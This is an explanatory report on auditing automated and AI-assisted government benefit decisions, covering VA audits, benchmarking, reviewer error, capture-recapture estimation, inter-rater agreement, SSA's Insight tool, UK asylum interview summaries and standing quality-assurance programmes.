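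One of VA's analysts had also warned about this in April 2020, in a defect report saying that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office responsible for survivors' benefits closed the report the same month without changing anything. It reasoned that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the death certificate, and that together they would satisfy the statute. The inspectors disagreed, partly because the letters used vague descriptions such as "The application" without the form number or date of receipt that VA's manual required. They found the same defect in decisions made more than three years after the analyst's report.

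In its formal response, VA maintained that the automated decisions complied with all legal requirements, arguing that the regulations set no minimum number of favourable findings and do not specify whether these belong in the decision or the letter. The second point could justify moving the findings from one document to the other, but the letters typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. VA staff had also agreed in May 2025 that the notices were deficient.

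VA also objected that the inspectors had not explained how they determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had not concluded this and had only tested an early suspicion. The sample supports their reply, since five payment errors in one group of 80 and four in the other are not evidence of a real difference.

VA argued that the checklists for manual claims are meant to catch variation between employees, which software doesn't have. This is a good reason for the checklists to differ, but it does not explain why the automation checklist left out legal requirements.

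After the inspectors presented their early results in March 2025, VA removed the requirement for long-form explanations from its manual, for both automated and manual decisions. Staff said that employees often wrote short explanations anyway. With this change, a deficiency in 159 of the 160 cases would no longer count as one, even if the software produced the same text. The inspectors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the manual still requires more detail in some cases, which the software cannot identify.

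The inspectors also checked 20 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. Twenty cases are plenty to confirm a defect that appears in almost every letter, but too few to monitor payment errors. If 5% of decisions were still wrong, there would be about a one in three chance that a sample of 20 included none of them.

The inspectors made three recommendations. The main one was to make the automated decisions and notices comply with the law and VA's guidance. It was still open in August 2026, according to the VA Office of Inspector General. VA had said it would move the automation to a new platform and finish the corrections by the end of October. The inspectors closed the other two recommendations on 8 July 2026. One was to revise the checklist, and the other was to ask VA's lawyers whether its modernisation plan for Congress complied with a 2022 law, because the plan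 did not disclose that software granted some claims without human involvement.

### Prospective benchmarking

Re-review can't show whether a system does better or worse than the officials it replaces. If 5% of automated grants have payment errors, VA's response should probably depend on whether employees make mistakes in 2% or 15% of similar claims. Employees' past error rates are a poor substitute for current ones, since the cases, staff and law may have changed.

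*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes prospective benchmarking to compare decisions made with and without an AI system fairly. When an agency introduces a system, it reserves a random set of new cases for officials to decide without it. The US Social Security Administration's Insight tool, for example, flags possible errors in draft disability decisions. The agency could switch Insight off for a random set of cases and compare those decisions with the rest.

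Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the system. To find out which group has more errors, the agency could have the same reviewers re-decide a sample from each without telling them which decisions were made with the system. Suppose they found errors in 50 of 1,000 decisions made with the system and 80 of 1,000 made without it. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.2, so the system would very likely be an improvement.

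Benchmarking can also reveal how a system changes the evidence and the way officials work. In Robodebt, if the department had handled some tax discrepancies through its old process, in which staff could get information from employers, many debts would probably have been smaller or disappeared. Re-reviewing the automated files alone would often have missed this. Engstrom and Ho add that benchmarking can expose automation bias, because it shows what officials decide without the software's suggestion. It can also show when a model is becoming outdated, help preserve officials' skills, and test a contractor's system when the agency can't inspect the code.

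A trial in Colorado shows how misleading a comparison with past work can be. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. Eight officials worked on a random selection of old claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others. Members of the state's quality team then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

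| Comparison | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|
| Model alone against the original questionnaire | Model 54%, original 31% |
| Trial officials without the model against the original | Trial officials 56%, original 26% |
| Trial officials with the model against those without it | No significant difference |

The model's questionnaires did better than the originals, but so did those that officials in the trial produced without its help. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these officials may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial. If the researchers had compared only the model's questionnaires with the originals, they might have recommended the model as an improvement. That comparison covered just 90 pairs, and the difference could be due to chance. All eight officials called the model useful, although it saved an average of only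 four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The Colorado trial used old claims and judged questions rather than final decisions, so it was not prospective benchmarking of a live system. It also illustrates a weakness of benchmarking, since officials may work more carefully when they know somebody will compare their decisions with the software's. Engstrom and Ho raise a related concern that staff who want the system to fail, perhaps because they fear for their jobs, might look unusually hard for problems. Staff who support it might look less carefully. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams do the reviews, and point out that unusually thorough work could at least help improve the system.

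Officials may also learn to look only for the errors that the software flags. Their decisions would then match the software's even when both were wrong. Engstrom and Ho recommend including people who had substantial experience before the system arrived, but this will become harder as those people retire.

The main drawback is that people in the reserved group miss any benefit of the system. If the software takes a day and an official takes three months, a widow could wait three months for money because of a lottery. Treating similar people differently at random may also seem unfair, and US law forbids agencies to act arbitrarily. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites legal scholars who argue that randomised trials are compatible with that law. The case for a lottery is strongest while the agency does not know which process is better. An agency could also reduce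 the harm by keeping the reserved group small, giving it enough staff and correcting any errors that reviewers find in either group.

Critics may object to making an agency evaluate software when it has never measured the accuracy of its staff. Ho and colleagues take this objection seriously, because demanding too much testing of new systems could keep old ones that work badly in use. They would match the amount of evaluation to the risk, from simple accuracy tests for software that digitises documents to field experiments and continued human review for software that decides claims. An agency with no accuracy figures for its staff could start collecting them when it introduces the system.

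Human decisions are also a poor standard of correctness. Nearly half of US refusals of food assistance in 2023 were wrong or came without adequate notice, according to Ho and colleagues. If software and an official disagree about a claim, the official may well be wrong, so it helps to re-review both groups instead of counting every disagreement as a software error. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical framework for a fuller comparison of officials alone, software alone, and officials who use the software.

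### Mistakes by the reviewers

Reviewers who re-decide a sample make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the estimate. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers detect 90% of these errors but also object to 1% of correct decisions. They will report an error rate of about 1.9%, nearly double the true rate.

An auditor who knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct for those mistakes. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about rare rule-breaking posts online, explains that estimating a low rate of false alarms requires checking many cases where nothing was wrong. The correction is also uncertain, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this uncertainty carries into the final estimate.

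Weights can magnify a reviewer's mistake. In the death-benefit audit, one false alarm outside the hypertension stratum would have added 89 decisions to the estimate of 418. VA's quality staff agreed with the inspectors' findings of error, which makes false alarms less likely but doesn't show whether the inspectors missed other errors.

### Using two teams to estimate missed errors

If two teams review the same decisions independently, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many errors both missed. Suppose Team A finds 40 errors and Team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team A found 20 of Team B's 30 errors, which suggests that its detection rate is two-thirds. If its 40 errors are two-thirds of the total, there are 60 errors in all:

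estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed an estimated 10. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. For small numbers, statisticians often use a version that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which here gives an estimated total of 59.5 errors instead of 60.

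The teams must record exactly which errors they found. If Team A objects to the start date of a payment and Team B objects to the amount, they have found two errors in one file. Counting these as a match would exaggerate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

The calculation also assumes that Team A is no more likely to find an error because Team B found it. This is doubtful for subtle errors, since some are harder for everyone to see. Suppose a set of decisions contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and each team independently finds 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones:

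| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each team | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 19 | 115 |

The formula gives a total of about 125 (90 × 90 ÷ 65), so the teams would conclude that they had missed about 10 errors. They actually missed 85, and 81 of those were subtle.

A completely shared blind spot is even worse, because it has no effect on the calculation. If both teams in the earlier example worked from an agency manual that misstated the law, and this caused another 500 wrong decisions, neither team would recognise any of them. They would still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, and estimate that they had missed 10 when they had missed 510.

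Theodoro (2026) demonstrated a similar failure in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which uses several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of them. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the remaining record could not show. The 95% confidence interval then contained the true number in only about 19% of tests, but it was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

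Language models could provide a second review team at low cost, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for nine independent judges with the same accuracy was less than one.

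If the teams' findings overlap too little, the estimate is too high. This can happen if one team concentrates on dates and the other on amounts. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which discusses the method for counting deaths at work in Norway, cites a warning that nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can use the third to examine the relationship between the other two. But a third team using the same manual would miss the same kinds of errors.

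Teams are more useful when they differ in what they know and what evidence they see. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* found that two official sources depended heavily on each other, so it combined them and compared the result with church records to estimate unreported deaths. Similarly, an agency could treat two groups of its own reviewers as one team, and use outside lawyers who work from the statute, or staff who contact claimants for missing documents, as the other. It could also add decisions with known errors to the sample and count how many each team catches, although this tests only for kinds of error that people have already thought of.

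## What domain experts add and how to work with them

Domain experts, such as claims specialists, benefits lawyers and clinicians, know the law, programme or subject that a decision concerns. A clinician reading a medical summary might notice that a figure listed as a blood pressure is really an oxygen level, which a programmer could easily miss. The programmer is better placed to find out why the software copied the figure and how many other summaries contain the same mistake.

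Blended expertise is technical and domain knowledge held by one person or by a team that works together closely. Glaze, Ho and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (2022) that people with both kinds of knowledge can quickly judge whether an idea fits the law and the daily work of an office and then build a prototype themselves. They add that government agencies struggle to keep such people because job descriptions and promotions usually reward a single specialism.

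### An expert's part in an audit

A scoring guide turns the law and the agency's practice into questions that different reviewers can answer in the same way. Suppose an auditor wants to check the software that VA began using in December 2021 for veterans who said their high blood pressure had worsened. The software searched a veteran's records and listed blood-pressure readings and medication on a summary sheet. A rater then set the severity rating, which depends on the "predominant" (most common or prevailing) pressure. A guide might include these questions:

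| Question | Where the expert looks | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sheet list every reading from the year before the claim? | All treatment records, including those the software can't search | A missing reading |
| Is each figure a blood pressure with the right date? | The original medical note | A different measurement or a wrong date |
| Did any reading come from a time of distress? | The reason for the visit | A reading from an emergency without that context |
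| Are there enough readings to decide? | The law and VA's manual | A rating without a medical examination that the rules require |

Expert knowledge matters most in the last two rows. A programmer may not know that blood pressure can rise during an emergency, or that the rating should reflect the veteran's usual condition. The guide should also give the source of each requirement, because the law, the manual and medical opinion may differ. Experts can then try the guide on a few cases and rewrite any question they interpret differently from one another.

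Next, the expert judges each case without seeing the system's answer. In this example, the expert would read the medical records, write down the readings and choose a rating before opening the summary sheet or the rater's decision. An expert who started with the sheet might check every reading on it and never look for the missing ones. Blind review is slow, since a veteran's file can run to thousands of pages.

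At least two experts should judge some of the same cases independently. When they disagree, they can compare the evidence they used, and may find that one of them overlooked a document. If they used the same evidence but applied different rules, they need an answer from whoever has authority over the rule. The auditor should keep the experts' original judgements as well as the agreed ones, because the disagreements show how reliable the guide is.

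The experts and engineers then look for causes. A reading may be missing because the software could not read a doctor's handwriting, had no access to the right database, or used a search rule that missed the wording in the note. These faults need different repairs. The expert can tell the engineers which omissions could change a rating, and the engineers can look for other claims with the same fault.

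### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two experts can agree on most cases simply because most decisions are right. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two experts each review the same 100 decisions:

| | Expert B: wrong | Expert B: right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert A: wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
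| Expert A: right | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 decisions. But each expert calls 15% of decisions wrong and 85% right, so if their judgements were unrelated, they would still agree on about 74.5% of cases:

expected agreement = (0.15 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85) = 0.745

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

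A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb calls 0.61 "substantial", but these experts agree on only half of the 20 decisions that at least one of them called wrong. The error rate could be from 10% to 20%, depending on how they resolve the other ten.

The same 90% agreement can produce very different values of kappa. In each row below, the experts split the disputed cases evenly:

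| Both say wrong | Both say right | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the experts do not agree on any error. An auditor who reported only the 90% agreement would hide this, so it is better to publish the full table along with kappa. Neither figure measures whether the experts are right, since two reviewers who misread the law in the same way could have a kappa of 1.

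### The 2023 audit of blood-pressure summaries

VA tested its blood-pressure software at its office in Boise, Idaho, before extending it to other offices. The VA Office of Inspector General drew two random samples of 30 claims from the 183 that the project completed between December 2021 and September 2022. Inspectors found deficient summary sheets in 28 of the 60 claims and wrong decisions in 16 (27%).

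One sheet included a blood-pressure reading dated 1 January 1902, although the veteran was born in 1959. It also listed several oxygen levels as blood pressures. The date is an obvious error, but an oxygen level can look like a plausible blood pressure. In another claim, VA staff had taken three readings on the same day, and only one was high enough for a larger payment. The sheet showed that reading and one of the others. A rater can't tell from the sheet alone that a reading is missing. The rater seems to have relied on those two readings and increased the rating. The inspectors found that the full evidence did not support the increase.

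VA's local quality reviewers had already examined 167 of the 183 claims, starting in June 2022, and the automation office had reported that the sheets were 100% accurate. When the inspectors presented their findings that November, the office's leaders could not explain why the results differed. One suggested that the local reviewers may not have been the best people for the job, as "their expertise was not in automation". VA then replaced the internal review with a contractor's. By January 2023, the contractor had examined 37 sheets and found errors in all of them.

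In its formal response to the audit, VA gave another explanation and asked the inspectors to remove the remark about the reviewers. It said the reviewers had noticed deficiencies and reported them to the automation office, which checked only whether the program's logic was faulty. If the program had worked as designed, the office did not count the deficiency as an error, so a sheet could omit an important reading and still count as accurate.

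If this account is right, the local reviewers knew enough to see that the sheets were wrong, and the office used the wrong standard. The reviewers might still have needed an engineer to find out why a reading was missing. The inspectors kept the remark because it reflected what VA's leaders had told them. Either way, nobody seems to have combined the reviewers' knowledge of claims with the engineers' knowledge of the software.

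The three reviews found deficiencies in 0%, 47% and 100% of the sheets they covered. They did not all cover the same sheets, and the contractor may have counted smaller faults than the inspectors did. But VA's review and the inspectors' overlapped heavily, so at least part of the difference came from what each counted as an error. A shared scoring guide would have exposed that disagreement before VA reported a figure.

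VA complained that the inspectors had no technologist on their team and had ignored the limits of software that reads handwriting and free text. The inspectors replied that they were judging whether the sheets supported accurate decisions, not evaluating the technology. This is a good answer as far as finding errors goes, because they could compare a sheet with the medical records without knowing how the software worked. A technologist would have been more useful for finding causes. The inspectors reported that the software missed evidence and could not search some record systems, but they left VA to identify the specific limitations.

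VA's ordinary quality reviews had almost no chance of measuring the problem because they selected claims at random from a much larger caseload. They included only three of the project's 183 decisions, and reviewers found no errors in those three. Even with an error rate of 27%, a random sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time (0.73³), so this result was weak evidence that the decisions were sound.

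The inspectors recommended better quality assurance for both the sheets and the final decisions. VA accepted this only in part, arguing that there was no direct link between the accuracy of decisions and the software that supported them. Raters had to review the whole file whatever the sheet contained. But raters told the inspectors that somebody might use only the sheet, and the claim with the missing third reading seems to be an example. The inspectors closed the quality assurance recommendation in September 2025 and the one on the accuracy of the sheets in December 2025, more than two years after the audit, according to the VA Office of Inspector General.

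### When experts disagree about the rules

The inspectors attributed the 16 wrong decisions mainly to unclear and conflicting guidance about how much evidence a rater needed, so better summary sheets would not have prevented most of them. VA had chosen high blood pressure for its first project because the rating criteria seemed objective, but they do not specify how many readings establish the predominant pressure.

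In December 2021, a leader of the automation project emailed the Boise office to say that one reading was enough if it fitted the other evidence and was not taken during a time of distress. VA's manual called for three readings at a medical examination. At the automation office's request, VA then changed the manual to allow a decision without an examination if the evidence was "otherwise adequate for rating purposes", but did not define the phrase. Raters on the project said they would decide an ordinary claim differently from an automated one. One VA quality reviewer counted a decision based on a single reading as an error, while another accepted such a decision.

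After meeting the inspectors in November 2022, VA asked its lawyers about the risk of using one blood pressure reading. The lawyers said the law did not prohibit it and the risk was minimal, because raters had to review all the evidence. The office responsible for compensation policy, which had not taken part in the request, then obtained a medical opinion that one reading could not establish the predominant pressure, because many factors affect blood pressure.

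The lawyers and the medical experts had answered different questions, so they did not necessarily disagree. One of the lawyers' officials told the inspectors that they would have consulted medical staff if VA had asked whether one reading was enough to determine the predominant pressure. A good first step in resolving such a dispute is to write down the exact question and give it to every expert whose knowledge it requires.

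In January 2023, the three offices involved agreed to require three readings for all claims, automated or not. VA's national quality staff then reviewed 35 automated claims that raters had decided on one reading, and 27 needed correction. This review was important because a new rule for future claims would not have helped veterans already affected by the old guidance.

It is less clear how many of the original decisions were unlawful. At VA's request, the inspectors changed their report to say that one reading was insufficient "under VA policy". Some of the 16 decisions may have complied with the law but not with the manual. In such cases, an auditor can report a separate error rate for each interpretation of the rule. For example, if 6 of 100 decisions are wrong under both interpretations and another 9 are wrong only under the stricter one, the error rate is 6% under the looser interpretation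 and 15% under the stricter one. The agency can correct the 6 immediately while someone with the authority to do so decides which interpretation applies to the other 9.

A majority vote among reviewers is weak evidence of what the law requires, because most of them may have learned the rule from the same manual. An agency's policy office can choose only among lawful interpretations, so auditors should look for court and tribunal rulings before they accept its view. In Robodebt, a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging long before the government gave it up.

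### What claimants' advocates know

Advocates often know about evidence that never reached the agency's file. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), on the use of AI in US disability benefits, came from a task force whose co-chairs included people from a legal aid organisation and an association of claimants' representatives. It explains that the Social Security Administration (SSA) generally finds high accuracy when it reviews disability claims that state offices have granted. But SSA's reviewers work from the file the state official assembled, and nobody knows whether bias affects what different offices put in their files.

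A claimant may have few medical records because of homelessness, a lack of insurance or a shortage of local clinics. Software looking for evidence of disability would find little in such a file, and so would an expert who read every page. But an advocate might know that the claimant's only doctor has retired, or that a former employer could describe the illness. The task force recommended training AI systems to recognise these thin files and suggest what information would complete them.

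Advocates can also recognise false matches. SSA has used private property databases to look for undeclared assets among people receiving benefits for those with very low incomes. According to the task force, this produced many false positives. A claimant's lawyer might already have a document showing that a house belongs to somebody else, when the official can see only the claimant's name next to it.

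As with appeals, auditors can't tell from advocates' cases how common an error is, and advocates have a duty to argue for their clients. An auditor could ask advocates to comment on the scoring guide and suggest test cases, then use a random sample and other reviewers to estimate the error rate. In Arkansas, legal aid lawyers found errors in the home-care algorithm that the agency had missed. Asking them before launch might have kept some clients from losing care.

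### The UK's AI summaries of asylum interviews

Between May and December 2024, Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. It also tested a tool that finds and summarises policy information about applicants' countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both pilots. EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that the interview summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case.

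Technical specialists checked every summary before an official used it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, according to the Home Office's *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question. Among the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. The 23% measures officials' confidence, not how many of those summaries contained errors.

The 9% also includes only the faults that the specialists noticed, so it is not a full error rate. Suppose a summary leaves out an applicant's statement that she once attended a meeting of a banned party. A technical specialist might regard the meeting as a minor detail, while an asylum lawyer would recognise that it could be the basis of her claim. The VA project's reviewers knew about claims but perhaps not about automation, whereas the Home Office's checkers may have had the opposite weakness. Asylum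 lawyers and experienced officials could estimate how much the specialists missed by reviewing a random sample of the summaries that passed.

The pilot's results might not carry over to regular use. If the Home Office stopped checking every summary in advance, officials would also receive the 9% of summaries that the specialists removed, but continuing the checks would use up some of the time saved.

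Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a digital rights organisation, also asks how the errors were distributed by nationality and language, which the overall rate can't show. In a legal opinion that EIN reported, lawyers pointed out that both tools write new text for the official to consider, rather than just indexing the original. An official can follow an index back to the applicant's words, but may accept a fluent summary without checking it against them.

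In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the government kept officials from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. The responsible minister emphasised in reply that the tool was an aid and could not decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). But as with VA's tools, an official could still rely on an incomplete summary. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for an independent investigation by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and for consultation with civil society before any future deployment.

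### How Social Security lawyers built Insight

Domain experts at SSA helped build a tool for finding errors. People denied disability benefits can eventually have a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to SSA's Appeals Council. The council's staff developed Insight, which checks written decisions for about 30 possible quality problems. Most of the detailed history comes from Kurt Glaze and three colleagues. Glaze proposed the tool, and one of the colleagues, Gerald Ray, helped run the appeals office, so their account is well informed but not independent.

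Much of the work came before anyone wrote the software. Members of the council mapped SSA's policy into a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Their staff began recording problems in a structured form instead of free text, including the reasons why the council and the courts sent cases back. The office used these records to find the rules that caused the most problems. It concluded that nearly all errors were inadvertent, and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result. It also made hundreds of changes to unclear procedures, which gave the later software a more consistent standard to apply.

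The office hired lawyers with backgrounds in fields such as statistics and computer science. They learned the work by deciding cases while looking for ways to use the data. Glaze, an SSA lawyer with an interest in computer science, proposed Insight in 2015. Legal experts then labelled examples so the software could learn to recognise problems.

Insight extracts findings and reasons from a decision and compares them with SSA's records, using both fixed rules and machine learning. For example, if a draft relies on a rule for people over a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. It shows a warning and links to the relevant policy, and an official decides whether there is a mistake and what to do about it. Hearing office staff can use it before the judge issues a decision, and appeals office staff use it to review decisions already issued.

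SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals office:

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors that staff recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to staff because of quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

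Staff who used Insight also finished cases an average of 4.7 days sooner. Use was voluntary, so these results may partly reflect more careful staff choosing the tool. Switching it off for a random set of cases, as Engstrom and Ho proposed, would give a fairer comparison.

Another internal study examined two of the warnings and found that each was right more than 86% of the time. This figure, called precision, doesn't show how many errors Insight missed. One user told the auditors that the software had not flagged legal errors in a decision. Of the 274 survey respondents who had used Insight, 203 found its warnings useful and 55 said they were inaccurate.

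The auditors also found that the lawyers who wrote the warnings knew the law well, but that SSA's policy office, which was responsible for keeping policy consistent across the agency, had not reviewed them. The appeals office had stopped tracking Insight's performance after its first five months because updating the reports by hand took too much work. At the hearing offices, SSA had not compared decisions written with and without Insight, so the auditors could not tell whether Insight improved them. SSA agreed with the auditors' recommendations to measure whether Insight met its goals, decide whether appeals staff should have to use it, and have the policy office review the warnings.

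Insight has remained in use. SSA (2024) listed it in an inventory of AI systems as a tool for officials at both hearings and appeals, and the National Academy of Social Insurance described the same uses in 2025. Glaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that SSA's internal studies linked Insight to better and faster work, but they acknowledged that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy had been limited.

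Even a very precise version of Insight would miss some subtle errors. It mainly checks whether a decision is consistent and follows policy, so a well-written decision that overlooks an important hospital record could pass. Finding that error would take someone who had read the medical file, or an advocate who knew the record existed.

### Writing law and code together in Catala

Insight checks decisions after somebody has drafted them. With Catala, the programming language that French researchers used to check family benefits, lawyers can help prevent errors while programmers are still writing the rules. *Catala*, a paper by lawyers and computer scientists, combines the language with pair programming, in which two people write a program together. The lawyer explains what a provision means, the programmer turns it into code, and both check the result.

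In Catala, the text of the law and the code appear side by side. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* describes this as a way for lawyers and programmers to compare their interpretations. Suppose one article of a law sets an income limit of $21,000 and a later article exempts carers. In an ordinary program, the code for these articles may be scattered across several files. In Catala, a lawyer and a programmer can write the limit beneath the first article and the exception beneath the second. The lawyer can then see whether the exception is there, and the programmer knows where to look when the legislature changes it.

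*Experience report* describes how researchers also used Catala to reproduce the part of the French family benefits agency's existing computer system that calculates housing benefits. The university reports two trial projects, one with that agency and one with the tax authority. This work shows that the approach can work on real legislation, but showing that it reduces errors would require comparing it with programs that agencies write in the usual way.

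According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, Catala is intended for laws that are "algorithms in disguise", which roughly define how to calculate a result from a set of facts. A housing benefit based on rent and income fits this well, but a rule that depends on the "predominant" blood pressure fits only after somebody has decided how many readings to require and how to treat one from an emergency room.

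A lawyer and a programmer writing VA's rule in Catala would probably have had to ask those questions before the first claim, but they would still have needed a doctor and the policy office to answer them. Catala's developers have mathematically proved that the main steps in turning it into working software are correct. The proof doesn't cover the pair's interpretation of the law, so if both had wrongly believed that one reading was enough, the program would have applied that mistake exactly as written.

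## Standing programmes for detecting errors

A one-off audit examines decisions from a fixed period and ends with a report. A standing programme has its own staff, budget and sampling plan, and keeps checking for as long as the agency makes decisions. Its staff can catch an error before the decision letter goes out, notice when a software update introduces a new fault, and test whether last year's correction worked. By contrast, the inspectors' audit of VA death benefits was a one-off, and a survivor whom VA's software underpaid in September 2023 could have waited two and a half years for its findings.

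The drawback is that the agency usually runs the programme itself and has an interest in good results.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, argue that a programme should improve the whole system rather than just correct one case after another. They recommend selecting cases in a way that represents the full caseload and also allows a closer look at particular sources of error. This usually takes several methods:

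| Part | What the agency does | Errors it is suited to find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Re-decides a random sample | Any kind that reviewers can recognise | Rare errors |
| Targeted review | Re-decides cases it suspects | Errors concentrated in one type of case | Errors nobody suspects |
| Automated flags | Runs software over every decision | Contradictions and miscalculations visible in the file | Facts missing from the file |
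| Planted errors | Adds test cases with known mistakes | Lapses in officials' attention | Mistakes nobody thought to plant |
| Staff and claimant reports | Investigates complaints and defect reports | Missing facts and faulty screens | Errors that look normal to everyone |
| Patterns in appeals | Counts reversals by issue, office and rule | Wrongful refusals and misunderstood rules | Overpayments and uncontested errors |
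| Monitoring over time | Compares results by month and software version | New faults after a change | Faults present from the start |

### Choosing which cases to review

Only random review can give an overall error rate without further information, but reviewers spend much of their time on sound decisions. Targeted review is more efficient when the agency already has a suspicion. Suppose reviewers pick 600 claims from people with irregular pay and find errors in 90 of them, or 15%. The agency can't apply that rate to all 100,000 of its decisions, because the reviewers chose these claims for being risky. If the 600 were a random draw from 5,000 claims of this type, the agency could estimate 750 errors in that group. To estimate the total, it would also need a sample of the other 95,000.

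*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits tests that measure how well AI applies written policies. It treats its targeted review of 41 cases from one test as evidence of particular errors, but not as a basis for estimating how common they are.

Targeting reviews can also distort decisions. In the early 1980s, SSA singled out judges who were especially inclined to grant disability benefits, until litigation and political opposition ended the programme. Reviewing only these judges would tend to find wrongful grants and miss wrongful refusals, and a judge could avoid scrutiny by refusing more claims. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn more generally that officials may take more care with cases they expect reviewers to choose and less with the rest.

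An unexplained difference is a better reason for targeting. The same report describes two judges in one SSA hearing office who dealt with the same population of claimants, yet one granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. These figures can't show which judge was wrong, but they are a good reason to review decisions by both.

Agencies do not always check whether targeted reviews help. GAO's *Veterans’ Disability Benefits* found that VA's benefits administration had not evaluated how its special reviews affected the accuracy rates they were meant to improve.

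Automated flags avoid the problem of selection by covering every decision, as SSA's Insight can do for written disability decisions, but officials may then look only for what the software flags. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which includes a small experiment with one model, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The random sample should therefore include decisions without flags.

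Reports from staff are useful only if somebody with authority reads them. VA closed its analyst's 2020 defect report on death benefits without changing anything. SSA has a more demanding procedure for its judges, who can object when the Appeals Council sends a case back to them. If the judge and the council member still disagree after exchanging views, two managers from each side try to settle it, and the council discusses the lessons more widely.

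To monitor change over time, an agency has to record which version of the software produced each decision. If errors rose in May, the agency could then check whether they came from an update in April. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that sufficiently important changes to a model trigger new legal procedures.

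### Why appeals are a biased sample

Suppose an agency grants 6,000 claims and refuses 4,000. Of these decisions, 200 of the grants and 200 of the refusals are wrong, so its error rate is 4%. Nobody appeals a grant. People appeal 60 of the wrongful refusals and 190 of the correct ones, and every appeal ends with the right answer.

The agency loses 60 of the 250 appeals against its decisions, or 24%, which is six times its true error rate. These appeals reveal only 15% of its 400 errors. If a legal aid office opened nearby and more people appealed, both percentages could change even if the quality of decisions stayed the same.

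Ho, Marcus and Ray explain that real appeals are unrepresentative because people tend to appeal when they expect to win, and often only those who have lost are allowed to. Many can't afford an appeal or find a lawyer. Being detained also affects an immigrant's chance of appealing, however flawed the original decision. The report also cites a study in which errors were about as common in unappealed decisions as in decisions overall, so a lack of appeals is poor evidence of accuracy.

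Appeals are also slow. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reported that veterans' disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve. Software updated every eight weeks would change about 45 times in that period.

An agency can still use patterns in appeals to decide where to look for errors. SSA made "heat maps" of the issues and offices with the most errors or returned cases, then used them to plan training and clarify its policies. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which reviews VA's benefit decisions, noticed that cases citing one precedent came back from court unusually often, so it wrote training materials on that precedent. A cluster like this may reflect a misunderstood rule, a recent court ruling or a law firm that files many appeals. Reviewers can find out which by re-deciding a sample of similar cases that nobody appealed.

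### Planted errors and quick approvals

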